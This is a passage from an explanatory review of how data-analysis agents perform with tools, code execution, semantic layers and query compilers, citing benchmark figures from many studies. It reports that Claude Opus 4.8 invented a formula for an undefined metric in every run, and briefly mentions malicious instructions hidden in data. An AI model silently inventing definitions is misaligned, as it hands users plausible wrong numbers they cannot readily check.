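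The form helped only where it suited the question. It had dedicated fields for questions about how data flows through a program, and on these Qwen 2.5 72B improved from 33.3% to 71.4%. On questions that combined data flow with the program's structure, the model scored 44.4% with either method. Among the small models, 35–47% of runs with the form failed, mostly because the models filled it in incorrectly.

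The test had only twenty tasks, and Narasimhan wrote the conversion software to cover all of them, so the form could express every question. A form would probably help less with SQL, because models are far better at SQL than at CPGQL. A semantic layer that compiles its own queries applies the same idea to business data.

### How far do results from programming carry over?

The finding that code alone is enough carries over fairly well to data analysis, because 45 of the 93 computing tasks in the execute_code study were about data engineering, data science or machine learning. The size of the shell's advantage carries over less well, because Mak and colleagues found that the shell beat tools by 24.6 points in the simulated software company, about four times its lead on professional analysis. The researchers built the tools for that test, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

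Programming agents can also catch more of their own mistakes than data-analysis agents can. A bad edit often breaks a test, and the agent can read the error and try again. In data analysis, code that counts refunds the wrong way still runs without an error. Letting the agent write code therefore probably does less to prevent silent errors in data analysis than its results in programming suggest.

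The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) found that Julius AI, a product made for data analysis, did not outperform the general coding agent Claude Code overall. Julius AI did relatively well on healthcare and manufacturing tasks but worse on commerce and retail banking. The products differ in more than their tools, so these results can't show what caused the difference, but they suggest that designing a product for data analysis isn't enough to make it more accurate.

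### Which features of a tool matter?

A tool should complete a whole calculation that users often need. Suppose the sales manager wants to know how much sales grew from the previous financial quarter. With small tools, the agent has to filter, add up, filter again, add up again, subtract and divide. If each of those six calls has a 97.8% chance of being right, about one answer in eight will be wrong. A single sales-growth function needs only one call, and a programmer can test it in advance. But it can't answer a question about growth among new customers unless someone has added that option, so larger tools tend to cover fewer questions.

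Large tools also matter less to an agent that writes code well. Mak and colleagues encouraged agents with a shell to save useful programs as tools and reuse them on later tasks. This lowered the average score on the professional tasks by 0.2 points, a difference well within chance. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for data analysis, in which one agent proposes tools for a whole collection of data and another fixes them after studying failed runs.

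**Input checking.** A tool can reject an invalid request before it does harm. SWE-agent's success rate fell from 18.0% to 15.0% when its edit command stopped checking for syntax errors. But a valid request can still be the wrong one. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared describing the same tools to a model in ordinary prose and in a strict format that lists each input and its allowed values. The strict format reduced invalid calls from 5.39 to 3.72 per run, but valid calls that made no progress rose from 0.93 to 3.03.

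The total number of bad calls barely changed, and the model completed none of the tasks with either description. The test covered only eight tasks and used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might do much better. But any input check has the same limit, because it can reject an invalid value but not a valid one that the user didn't mean. For example, a sales-growth function can reject a fifth quarter, but it can't detect that the agent used the calendar quarter when the manager meant the financial one. If the function has no default and the agent must specify the type of quarter, the user can at least check that choice.

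**Error messages and other feedback.** The tools in *InData* fix simple type errors and otherwise return a short description of the problem. More detail doesn't always help. Sigdel and Baral found that the strict format led to no fewer invalid calls when they added messages identifying the faulty field, though their model may have been too small to use the messages. SWE-agent's success rate was 18.0% when it saw 100 lines of a file at a time, 14.3% with 30 lines and 12.7% with the whole file. It also gets an explicit message when a command runs but produces no output. A data tool could similarly report when a filter leaves zero rows, which might have alerted the agent in *AgentGym2* when it emptied its table of doctors.

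Extra tools take up space in the prompt and give the model more chances to pick the wrong one. In *InData*, small models did much better when they saw only the tools a question required. A one-billion-parameter model's score on easy questions rose from 11.1% to 42.8%. Large models did not benefit, and gpt-oss-120b's score on easy questions fell from 98.3% to 92.0%, perhaps because the extra tools had given it alternatives when its first choice failed.

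A poorly designed tool can be worse than none. One version of SWE-agent's search tool showed matches one at a time, and the agent often looked through every match until it ran out of money or room in its context window. The agent fixed 12.0% of the problems with that tool and 15.7% with no special search tool. The software company Vercel removed most of its data agent's tools. For an agent that can already run code, the tools most worth keeping are those that supply information it can't work out itself, such as the dates of a company's financial quarters.

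## Do shared business definitions and query compilers reduce errors?

Shared definitions reduce errors a lot when a model would otherwise have to guess what a business term means. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026), adding a short document of definitions to the prompt raised three models' accuracy on questions about a retailer by 17 to 23 percentage points. Software can also enforce definitions, which prevents certain mistakes completely. There is less evidence that SQL written by software gives more accurate answers than SQL written by a capable model that has read the definitions.

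### From "monthly revenue by region" to SQL

A semantic layer defines a company's metrics (quantities to calculate, such as revenue), its dimensions (attributes to group or filter by, such as region) and the relationships between its tables. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), the layer also limits which joins and filters a query may use.

Suppose a manager at an invented company asks for "monthly revenue by region" for 2026. The company's semantic layer has these entries:

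| Entry | Kind | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| revenue | Metric | Order amounts minus refunds, completed orders only |
| order month | Dimension | Month of the order date |
| customer region | Dimension | Region in the customer's record |
| orders to customers | Join | Match on customer ID |

The model matches the manager's words to these entries and writes a short semantic query instead of SQL. In the format that Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, use for their agent, the query has three lists:

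- **Metrics:** revenue
- **Group by:** order month, customer region
- **Filters:** order date in 2026

A compiler, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, looks up each entry and writes the SQL:

```sql
SELECT date_trunc('month', o.order_date) AS order_month,
       c.region,
       SUM(o.amount - o.refund) AS revenue
FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
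WHERE o.status = 'completed'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-01-01'
  AND o.order_date < '2027-01-01'
GROUP BY 1, 2
```

The compiler is deterministic, so the same semantic query always produces the same SQL. The filter for completed orders comes from the definition, so the model can't omit it. Unlike the tools in *InData*, which each did one small step, the compiler handles the whole request at once. But the model still has to choose the right entries. If the layer also had an entry for the store's region, the model could choose that one by mistake, and the compiler would produce valid SQL that answers the wrong question.

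People use the term "semantic layer" for two different things. In one, the model is given business definitions as text but still writes the SQL itself, so it can fail to subtract refunds even when the definition of revenue includes that step. In the other, software enforces the definitions, either by rejecting SQL that breaks them or by compiling the SQL itself.

### Definitions as text

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the text version with 100 questions about a sample retail database of 25 tables. They gave each model the structure of all the tables and had it write one query per question, without running anything first. They then repeated the test with a document of about 9,000 characters (the paper says 4 KB) added to the prompt. The document explained which tables to use, how to calculate metrics such as return rate, and how to interpret vague terms. They excluded one question because its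 reference query ran out of memory.

| Model | Structure only | With definitions | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document made far more difference than the choice of model. Without it, models often added up daily inventory counts over the whole period, which gave stock levels about 1,000 times too high. They also took "last quarter" to mean the most recent calendar quarter and got empty results, because the data ended in 2009.

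The paper's title describes a benchmark of both hallucination and accuracy, but the paper gives no separate rate for "silent hallucination", its term for a silent error in a query. It gives examples and leaves the count to future work. The test therefore shows that the models made fewer mistakes with the document, but not whether the remaining mistakes were easier to notice.

The gain may be larger than a typical company would see. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells a semantic layer, and they deliberately included questions that depend on the dataset's conventions. For example, "sales" on its own means online sales, which a model without the document could only guess. Written hints made little difference to the agents that Ma and colleagues tested, but those agents could explore the data. An agent that can run queries would soon find that the data stops in 2009.

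However, agents can't learn every rule by exploring the data. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) tested agents that could run queries on DABStep, a benchmark about card payments. One question asks for the average fee on a €50 credit transaction. In the fee table, a blank in the credit column means the fee applies to every transaction. An agent that treats blanks as unknown leaves those fees out and answers 0.353053 instead of 0.352294.

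Ye gave agents tools for looking up such rules, then emptied every definition while keeping the tools and instructions the same. This separates the effect of the definitions from the effect of having to look things up. Here are the results on hard questions:

| Model | Table structure only | Lookup tools, no content | Manual in the prompt | Lookup tools with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
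| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

The definitions themselves added 26 to 36 points for every model. Pasting the payment company's manual into the prompt helped less, even though the manual contains the rule about blanks. Ye suggests that an agent is more likely to apply a rule it has just looked up than one in the middle of a long prompt. But the definitions also settled some questions that the manual leaves open, which accounts for part of their advantage.

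The definitions were about fees, as were most of the hard questions, and the gain was limited to that subject. On the few hard questions about other subjects, agents with definitions did no better than agents with the manual.

### Checks that reject bad queries

Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tested a system that checks the SQL a model writes before running it:

1. The prompt gives the model the approved metrics, dimensions and joins, plus a rule about which rows this user may see.
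2. The model writes SQL, or declines and gives a reason, such as an undefined metric.
3. Software checks the SQL for faults such as unknown columns, altered formulas, unapproved joins, double counting, missing filters and rows the user may not see.
4. If the software finds a fault, it returns a list of problems, and the model can revise the query up to three times.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 100 questions about a fictional group of car dealers, with and without GROUND. The first four rows show the share of questions with each fault, and the last row covers the 82 questions that required SQL.

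| | Table structure only | Definitions as text | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required filter | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Broke the user's access rule | 78% | 35% | 0% |
| Double counting | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Unapproved join | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Correct values | 0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |

Pillai concludes that definitions improve the metrics but only enforcement protects private data. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the model given the definitions as text wasn't given the access rule and so couldn't have followed it. With GROUND, only 9 of the 82 SQL questions needed any revision, which suggests that the model usually followed the rule when given it. The check still matters, because a company needs private data protected every time.

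GROUND's zero violation counts are also less surprising than they look, because the checks that rejected faulty queries were also used to count violations. Any fault they can't detect would not appear in the results. Pillai repeated the test on real US vehicle-safety complaints, using 40 handwritten reference queries. The model given definitions as text broke the access rule on 33% of those questions, while GROUND again broke it on none.

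Pillai then wrote 40 harder questions, many about metrics that sound plausible but have no definition, such as "injury rate". GROUND ran three times with each of four models. No query in any run omitted a required filter or broke an access rule. The results were less reliable where the model had to use its own judgement. The table's last column gives the average for two simpler systems that had no definitions.

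| Model | Invented or altered a metric | Declined or asked correctly | Correct values | Correct values without GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% | 86% | 86% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 83% | 60% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 71% | 25% | 32% |

When asked for a year-over-year change, which had no approved definition, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs. The software can check for a required filter because someone has listed it in advance. Nobody can list every undefined metric a user might ask for, so the model has to notice that a definition is missing. It also has to judge for itself when to ask a clarifying question.

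Enforcement also didn't make the two weaker models more accurate. Pillai suggests that the prompt's length, about 10,000 tokens, may have burdened Llama. In the main test, GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the model given only the table structure and took about 1.3 times as long.

### Does it help if software writes the SQL?

A compiler can prevent mistakes that are hard to see in a query's result. Suppose an insurance policy has two premium payments, of $100 and $200, and three claims. A query that joins them all produces six rows, one for each pairing of a payment and a claim, so the premiums add up to $900 instead of $300. The compiler in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) prevents this by totaling the premiums and claims separately before joining them.

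The model in Ai's compiler system can't write SQL. It chooses from metrics and table connections that the software offers for each question. On 38 insurance questions, each asked three times, the system answered 37 correctly all three times. When the same model wrote SQL from the table structure, it answered only 21 correctly all three times and gave clearly wrong answers in 29 of 114 runs. The compiler system gave no clearly wrong answers and refused once.

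Ai's comparison can't separate the effect of the compiler from the effect of the definitions, because the model that wrote its own SQL had no definitions. Ai also developed the compiler while looking at the benchmark's questions.

The insurance questions come from a benchmark by data.world, a company that sells this kind of approach. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) reported that GPT-4 was 16.7% accurate when it wrote SQL and 54.2% accurate when it queried a knowledge graph, a map of business concepts and how they relate. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

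dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer with a compiler, has published a newer result. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, ran 11 of the insurance questions 20 times each. At first, the semantic layer scored 72.7% and direct SQL 64.5%. The layer got every run wrong on three questions because its compiler couldn't express the joins they needed. As dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* explains, the company then created extra data models specifically for those questions. With them, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 84.1% with direct SQL and 100% through the semantic layer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% and 98.2%.

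The new data models raised GPT-5.3 Codex's direct SQL score by 19.6 points and the semantic layer added another 15.9, so better-organised tables helped it more than the compiler did. Eleven questions are also too few to tell good systems apart. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports that another vendor's system answered correctly in all 220 runs without hand-written data models.

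Ganz and Perigaud's stronger argument is that the user sees an error message when a compiler can't express a question, while a model writing its own SQL may return a plausible wrong number. But their claim that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data" goes too far, because the model can still choose the wrong metric.

Kim and colleagues' agent scored 94.15% on Spider2-snow, a set of 547 tasks on large, realistic company databases. The agent explores the data by writing semantic queries, and the compiler returns SQL with a few sample rows. The agent then writes the final query itself, copying table names, formulas and joins from that SQL, because semantic queries can't express many of the calculations the tasks need. The 94.15% is therefore not really a score for the compiler. Kim and colleagues compare it with systems that scored 2–31%, but those systems had no hand-written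 definitions, and at least some used older models.

Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, later tested whether this agent needed the compiler. In one version, a simple lookup replaced it and returned only the table and column behind each business term. The table shows success rates for two of the models:

| Model and database system | Compiler | Lookup only | Neither |
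|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5% | 64.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% |

The lookup beat the compiler in all eight of the study's settings, and significantly in six. On BigQuery, 67 of the 436 metrics didn't compile or run, and the agent built on the compiler's SQL in only about 10 of 197 tasks. It used turns on the compiler and then wrote the answer by hand. These results are evidence against an incomplete compiler that the agent has to work around, but they don't show that a compiler does worse when it can handle the whole question.

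The database company MotherDuck got a similar result on DABStep. In its *AI Writes the Semantic Layer*, an agent scored 100% with definitions in plain text and SQL, and 95% with a compiled semantic layer, which used 2.5 times as many tokens. MotherDuck sells a product that stores definitions as text, so its test and dbt Labs' test each favoured the approach sold by the company that ran it.

Ye's comparison is more informative because the text and compiled versions had the same content. Ye turned the fee definitions into ready-made queries, which gave the right answer on all 176 tasks they covered. Agents that read the definitions and wrote their own SQL solved between 60.8% and 94.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of those tasks. Ready-made queries would therefore help weaker models much more than the strongest one. But they covered only about half of the hard questions, and an agent would still have to choose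 the right query and fill in its inputs.

### Who wrote the definitions?

A semantic layer can score well because its authors prepared it for the test questions. The studies differ a lot in this respect:

| Test | Link between the definitions and the questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | An analyst who knew the data but hadn't seen the final questions wrote them | 68.7% |
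| Ye | Ye wrote them from the manual, reportedly before reading any questions | 77.4% (hard questions) |
| Pillai, car dealers | Software generated most of the reference answers from the definitions | 95.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | People wrote them for each database, and the authors warn of overfitting | 94.15% |
| Ai | Ai developed the compiler while examining the questions | 97.4% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | A language model added data models so that the layer could answer these questions | 100% |
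| MotherDuck | A language model used the manual and sample questions with answers | 100% |

Scores are lowest on the two tests that most clearly separate the definitions from the questions. The tests also differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that fitting the definitions to the questions explains the gap. Still, a company shouldn't expect scores of 95–100% on questions that nobody anticipated.

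Kim and colleagues worry that someone using their system who keeps revising a description to raise a test score may gradually turn it from a general note about the data into a hint at the expected answer. The score would go up, but the agent would become less reliable on new questions. They recommend reviewing descriptions as carefully as code and keeping formulas and joins in separate fields.

Testing on held-back questions doesn't fully solve the problem if those questions resemble the examples. According to MotherDuck's *Do AI Agents Need a Semantic Layer?* (2026), the company built its layers from 26 question-and-answer pairs and tested them on roughly 400 others. But Ye found that DABStep's 450 questions are variations on 113 patterns, and 27 of those patterns account for three quarters of the benchmark.

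### What does upkeep cost?

Definitions need maintenance whenever the data changes. Khoeurn and colleagues renamed every table and column in 30 databases but left old names in 213 of 2,312 descriptions (about 9%). Gemini's success rate with the compiler fell from 80.0% to 69.1%, then rose to 79.0% once the descriptions used the new names. Moving to a different database system also takes work. To run the agent on BigQuery, the researchers had to convert 2,502 formulas written for another system.

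Ye points out that a company can write one description for a whole subject, such as fees, but has to build and maintain a ready-made query for each metric. Ai considers a compiler worthwhile when definitions are stable, questions involve complicated joins, and wrong answers have serious consequences. For simpler or one-off questions, Ai suggests that a model with written definitions may be better.

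Language models can do some of this work. MotherDuck had a model rebuild its semantic layer many times a day and argues that companies should maintain a set of questions with known answers instead. But someone still has to confirm those answers and update them when a business rule changes.

### One answer for everyone, right or wrong

A shared definition can settle an ambiguity for a whole company, not just for the one user who answers a clarifying question. Suppose the sales manager's company defines sales as net of refunds, a quarter as a financial quarter, and growth as the change from the quarter before. Everyone who asks how much sales grew last quarter should then get the same answer every time, a fall of 7%, and the agent doesn't need to ask what they mean.

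But that answer is wrong for a manager who is negotiating with a delivery company and needs sales before refunds, because the refunded orders had to be shipped too. The number comes from an approved definition, and running the agent again gives the same result, so the manager has little reason to doubt it. Similarly, the retail document defines "sales" as online sales, so a store manager who asks for sales would get a total that leaves out the stores.

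One decision can affect many answers. The manual doesn't explain what an empty list means in the fee table, so Ye had to decide, and treated it as "applies to everything". The compiled definitions matched the benchmark's answers. Reversing that decision would have changed the answers to 87 of 97 questions.

Reasonable defaults can also be wrong. Three questions in Pillai's car-dealer test didn't specify a year, and GROUND assumed the current year to date, while the reference answers were for 2025. GROUND is designed to show the definitions and filters behind each answer, so the user has a chance to notice such a mismatch. If a company uses both gross and net sales, its semantic layer should define them under separate names, and the agent may still have to ask which one the user wants.

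## How much freedom should a data-analysis agent have?

How much freedom a data-analysis agent should have depends mainly on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. An agent restricted to verified metrics makes few mistakes but has to refuse some questions, while an agent that writes its own queries can attempt any question. OpenAI and Vercel both reported better results after giving their data agents fewer tools. These reports are limited evidence for giving agents more freedom, because both agents relied on carefully maintained definitions and neither company ran a controlled experiment.

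### Coverage and accuracy

For an agent that uses tools or a semantic layer for every question they cover:

share answered correctly = coverage × accuracy within coverage + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the fallback

The fallback is whatever the agent does with the remaining questions. If it refuses them, the fallback's accuracy is zero.

Suppose a company's tools cover 80% of questions and the agent gets 98% of those right. If it refuses the rest, it answers 78.4% of all questions correctly and 1.6% wrongly. An agent that writes its own code for every question gets 84% right and 16% wrong, which means more correct answers but ten times as many wrong ones.

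An agent could also use the tools where it can and write code for everything else. Suppose that free code is 87.5% accurate on the questions the tools cover and 70% accurate on the others, which fits its overall accuracy of 84%. The combined agent would then answer 78.4% + 0.2 × 70% = 92.4% of the questions correctly.

To choose between these designs, a company has to put a price on a wrong answer. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses a score that does this. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal to answer an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. Refusing a question that the database can't answer also earns 1 point, but the example assumes there are none of those. Per 100 questions, the three designs score as follows:

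| Design | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 78.4 | 1.6 | 20 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| Free code only | 84.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 68.0 | 20.0 |
| Tools, then free code | 92.4 | 7.6 | 0 | 84.8 | 62.0 |

Free code alone beats tools alone only if λ is below about 0.39, when a wrong answer is nearly harmless. Adding the fallback is better than refusing as long as λ is below about 2.3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, gives the general rule that a system should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ / (λ + 1). When λ is 4, that threshold is 80%, so an agent whose fallback is right 70% of the time should refuse instead of using it.

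Ganz and Perigaud's insurance test provides real figures for the formula. Before dbt Labs added the extra data models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the semantic layer to answer the eight covered questions correctly in every run. When Sonnet wrote its own SQL, it scored 62.5% on those eight and 70.0% on the other three. Using the layer first and SQL for the rest would give about 92% overall, well above either method alone. Three questions are far too few to predict how well a fallback would do elsewhere. Accuracy within coverage also varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring only about 87% on the eight covered questions.

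The formula also assumes that the agent can identify which questions its tools cover. If the combined agent answers 4 of the 20 uncovered questions with a metric that is similar to the one the user requested, but not the same, wrong answers that look verified rise from 1.6 to 5.6 per 100.

### OpenAI's in-house agent

Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe an agent built on GPT-5.2 for a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users. They first gave it all their tools, but several overlapped, which confused the agent, so they merged some and restricted others. Highly prescriptive prompts also made results worse, because questions that look alike often differ in their details and rigid instructions led the agent to take the wrong approach. It did better with general guidance on what to achieve.

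OpenAI still uses some instructions. Employees kept running the same routine analyses, so the team added reusable instructions for jobs such as weekly business reports, where the steps rarely change. Emma Tang, who leads data infrastructure at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that the model was overconfident and would settle on a table too early. The team now prompts it to check more sources before it starts the analysis, and Tang says that results improve when it spends longer on this. This instruction adds a step to the procedure but leaves the agent to work out which table is right.

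When a request is unclear, the agent asks a clarifying question. If nobody replies, it applies a default. For example, if a question about business growth gives no dates, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. This lets it finish the work while the user is in a meeting, but growth over seven days can differ a lot from growth over 30. By the value-of-asking rule, a default makes sense when a wrong guess would do little harm. The agent lists its assumptions with each answer, so the user can at least see which period it chose.

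To find the right data, the agent can also draw on past queries, experts' descriptions of tables, company documents and corrections saved from earlier conversations. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adds facts from the code that produces each table, such as whether the table leaves out some users. In one example, the agent was still working after 22 minutes on a question about daily users of an image feature when it had no saved corrections. With them, it finished in 1 minute 22 seconds.

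Xu and colleagues continuously test the agent against questions with hand-written SQL. Their account includes no scores, so readers cannot tell how much the agent gained from fewer tools or looser prompts.

### Vercel's d0

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells tools for building AI agents, simplified its agent much more. Its text-to-SQL agent, d0, answers employees' questions in Slack and handles over 1,200 requests a day, according to AI Council's *We Solved Agent Building*. Qu explains in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* that d0 originally had 17 specialised tools, including one each for finding ways to join tables, checking SQL and clarifying the user's intent. Vercel replaced them with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that runs SQL.

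The shell gives d0 access to a folder of files that make up Vercel's semantic layer. The agent searches these files for the relevant metrics, dimensions and joins, then writes the SQL itself. Qu compared the two versions on five queries:

| | 17 tools | Shell and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
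| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

Qu presents the first row as a rise from 80% to 100%, but the difference is a single query. An agent that succeeds on 80% of queries would get all five right about a third of the time. The step counts are also hard to reconcile. Five queries at 12 steps each make 60 steps, yet Qu reports that the old agent took 100 steps on its worst query alone.

ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) suggests that a newer model may explain part of the improvement. That seems unlikely, since Qu's code for both versions specifies Claude Opus 4.5. But Vercel changed the tools, the prompts and the information the agent could read all at once, so the test can't show which change helped.

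The new d0 also has some restrictions. Vercel says the agent queries the data warehouse through a read-only schema. The company also released the agent's shell software, which by default interprets commands itself and can't launch arbitrary programs, according to Vercel's *Introducing bash-tool for filesystem-based context retrieval*.

### When SQL beat the shell

Vercel later invited Ankur Goyal of Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI, to test whether a shell is all an agent needs. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) compares three agents on questions about software projects on GitHub, such as how many open issues mention "security". All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but one queried a database, another used a shell to work through the same data in JSON files, and the third could only search and read those files.

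| Interface | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File search and reading | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

This first run put the shell at a disadvantage. The agent didn't know how the files were structured, and some commands timed out because the software was slow at checking 68,000 files. Five of the expected answers also needed correcting. One question asked which repositories had the most unique issue reporters, but it was unclear whether to count by repository or by organisation. After Braintrust and Vercel fixed these problems, the gap narrowed considerably, though Goyal gives no new percentages.

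Goyal then gave one agent both SQL and a shell. It ran SQL queries and checked the results by searching the files, and it consistently scored 100%. It used about twice as many tokens as the agent with SQL alone, which occasionally made mistakes in later runs.

These results are consistent with Vercel's experience with d0, which uses the shell to find out what a metric means and SQL to calculate it. Goyal's shell agent had no database, so it had to do the calculations by searching and filtering thousands of files. The shell did better than predefined tools in the study by Mak and colleagues, but its tasks involved documents and spreadsheets, for which SQL would often be little use.

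### What the freer agents relied on

Qu says that d0's new design works because the semantic layer is good documentation. If the layer had inconsistent names and undocumented joins, d0 would only produce "faster wrong queries". Tang gives similar advice about OpenAI's agent. The team found that the agent did better with a small amount of accurate, curated information than with everything they could give it.

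*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more direct test of this, in which the company let its own data agent search thousands of SQL files from past dashboards and analyses. The agent read them before every answer, yet accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For about 80% of the questions it got wrong, the files contained the answer. Past queries show how someone calculated a number, but not whether that calculation fits the new question.

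Curated instructions made far more difference. They raised the agent's score on Anthropic's tests from at most 21% to above 95%. The instructions specify which sources to use and describe common mistakes, so the gain includes the effect of the business facts they contain. Anthropic also keeps improving them in response to failed tests and users' corrections, so accuracy on unfamiliar questions may be lower. When the instructions were not properly maintained, accuracy fell from about 95% to 65% in a month.

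A fair test of the effect of freedom would change only the tools, not the model, the definitions or the rest of the prompt, and would use hundreds of questions. Neither OpenAI nor Vercel reports such a test, and both sell the technology they used, which gives them a reason to publish success stories. Their accounts show that an agent with good documentation may not need a separate tool for every step, which fits the results for small tools in *InData*. They are not evidence that an agent can work without the documentation.

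### Privacy, damage and audit

Restrictions can be worthwhile even if they don't make answers more accurate. The tools in *InData* protected privacy but made answers to hard questions much less accurate. Most companies instead limit which data the agent can reach and let it write its own queries within those limits.

One way to restrict an agent is to give it the same access as the person asking. OpenAI's agent can query only the tables that its user may already read. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, the documentation for a commercial data agent, describes the same approach down to individual rows and columns. Like the access rule in GROUND, these limits hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

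Anthropic's Slack agent uses one shared account (Peng and Zhao, 2026, *Self-service data analytics in Slack*). Anyone who can message the agent can ask about anything the account can read, so Anthropic gives the account access only to approved tables and hides columns with personal data. Only the data team can add the agent to a channel, because adding it gives everyone there the same access.

Access limits can cause silent errors. Suppose a sales manager who is allowed to see only the rows for the northern region asks for total sales. The query runs normally and returns the northern total, which the manager may mistake for the company's total. An agent should therefore report when an access rule has removed rows.

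Other restrictions limit the damage an agent can do. OpenAI's agent can write only to a temporary area that the company regularly wipes. Vercel's *eve Data Analyst*, a template that other companies can use to build an agent, allows only one read-only query at a time and stops queries that run too long. It also blocks outgoing network connections, which makes it harder for malicious instructions hidden in the data to cause a leak. If the database estimates that a query will use a lot of computing resources, the user has to approve it first. This approval step helps limit computing use, but it doesn't test whether the query answers the right question.

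Some safety limits can affect an agent's answers. The agent in OpenAI's *Build a data agent*, a guide for developers, receives at most 100 rows from each query. If it retrieves individual orders and adds them up itself, it could miss every order after the hundredth. It has to add them up in SQL, where the limit applies only to the result.

Restrictions also make an agent's work easier to audit. Xu and colleagues show a SQL query of more than 180 lines and note that it is hard to tell whether it uses the right tables and columns. If the agent calls a verified metric instead, a reviewer mainly has to check the metric's name, the filters and the dates. For other queries, a company needs good records. Anthropic labels every query from its Slack agent with the conversation and, where possible, the user, so that the data team can trace an answer.

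### Verified metrics first, free queries second

A company doesn't have to choose between verified metrics and free queries. Anthropic's main data agent must try the semantic layer first:

1. It searches for a metric, dimensions and standard filters that match the question.
2. If it finds them, software compiles the request into SQL and runs it.
3. If there is no suitable metric, or the request doesn't compile, the agent reads the reference documents for that subject and writes its own SQL.
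4. A second agent looks for mistakes in the query, and the first agent has to fix any serious ones.
5. The answer ends with a note that gives its source, how recent the data is and which team owns it.

The instructions also list excuses the agent must not use for skipping the semantic layer, such as the question needing a join. According to Anthropic, most wrong answers come from the agent writing its own filters for groups of customers or users that the layer already defines. In Anthropic's tests, adding a review of this kind raised accuracy by 6%, but used 32% more tokens and made answers take 72% longer.

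dbt Labs' *Answering Natural Language Questions with dbt* adds an intermediate step. If a metric exists but lacks a detail the user wants, such as sales by representative, the agent takes the SQL behind the metric and edits it. This keeps much of the verified calculation, but the edit can introduce an error. For example, a new join might count some orders twice. The agent should therefore not present the result as a verified metric. dbt Labs also tells the agent to try every available method before it says that it can't answer. That makes sense for casual questions, but when a wrong answer is costly, it should sometimes stop earlier.

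Anthropic's Slack agent can write SQL on approved tables, but if a question needs other data, it says so instead of guessing. Many of its users don't know the data well and may see only a single number in a chat, so they have little chance of spotting a mistake.

Marking answers as unverified can make a fallback worthwhile. In the earlier example with λ = 4, using free code for the remaining questions scored 62 points, while refusing them scored 72. Suppose a wrong answer loses only 2 points if the agent marks it as unverified, because some users will check it. The fallback then scores 74, slightly better than refusing.

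That depends on users noticing the mark and acting on it. Anthropic says its notes are one of its few defences against silent errors and that it has no robust solution to them yet. A mark of approval can also mislead. An answer that Databricks labels "Trusted" comes from SQL that an expert supplied, but the user may have meant a different metric.

A company can also use fallback answers to find gaps in its definitions. dbt Labs instructs the agent to answer the question and then suggest adding the missing metric. Anthropic tracks the share of queries that go through its approved definitions, a rough measure of coverage in daily use. When that share falls in one part of the business, usually either the instructions are out of date or people have started asking something new.
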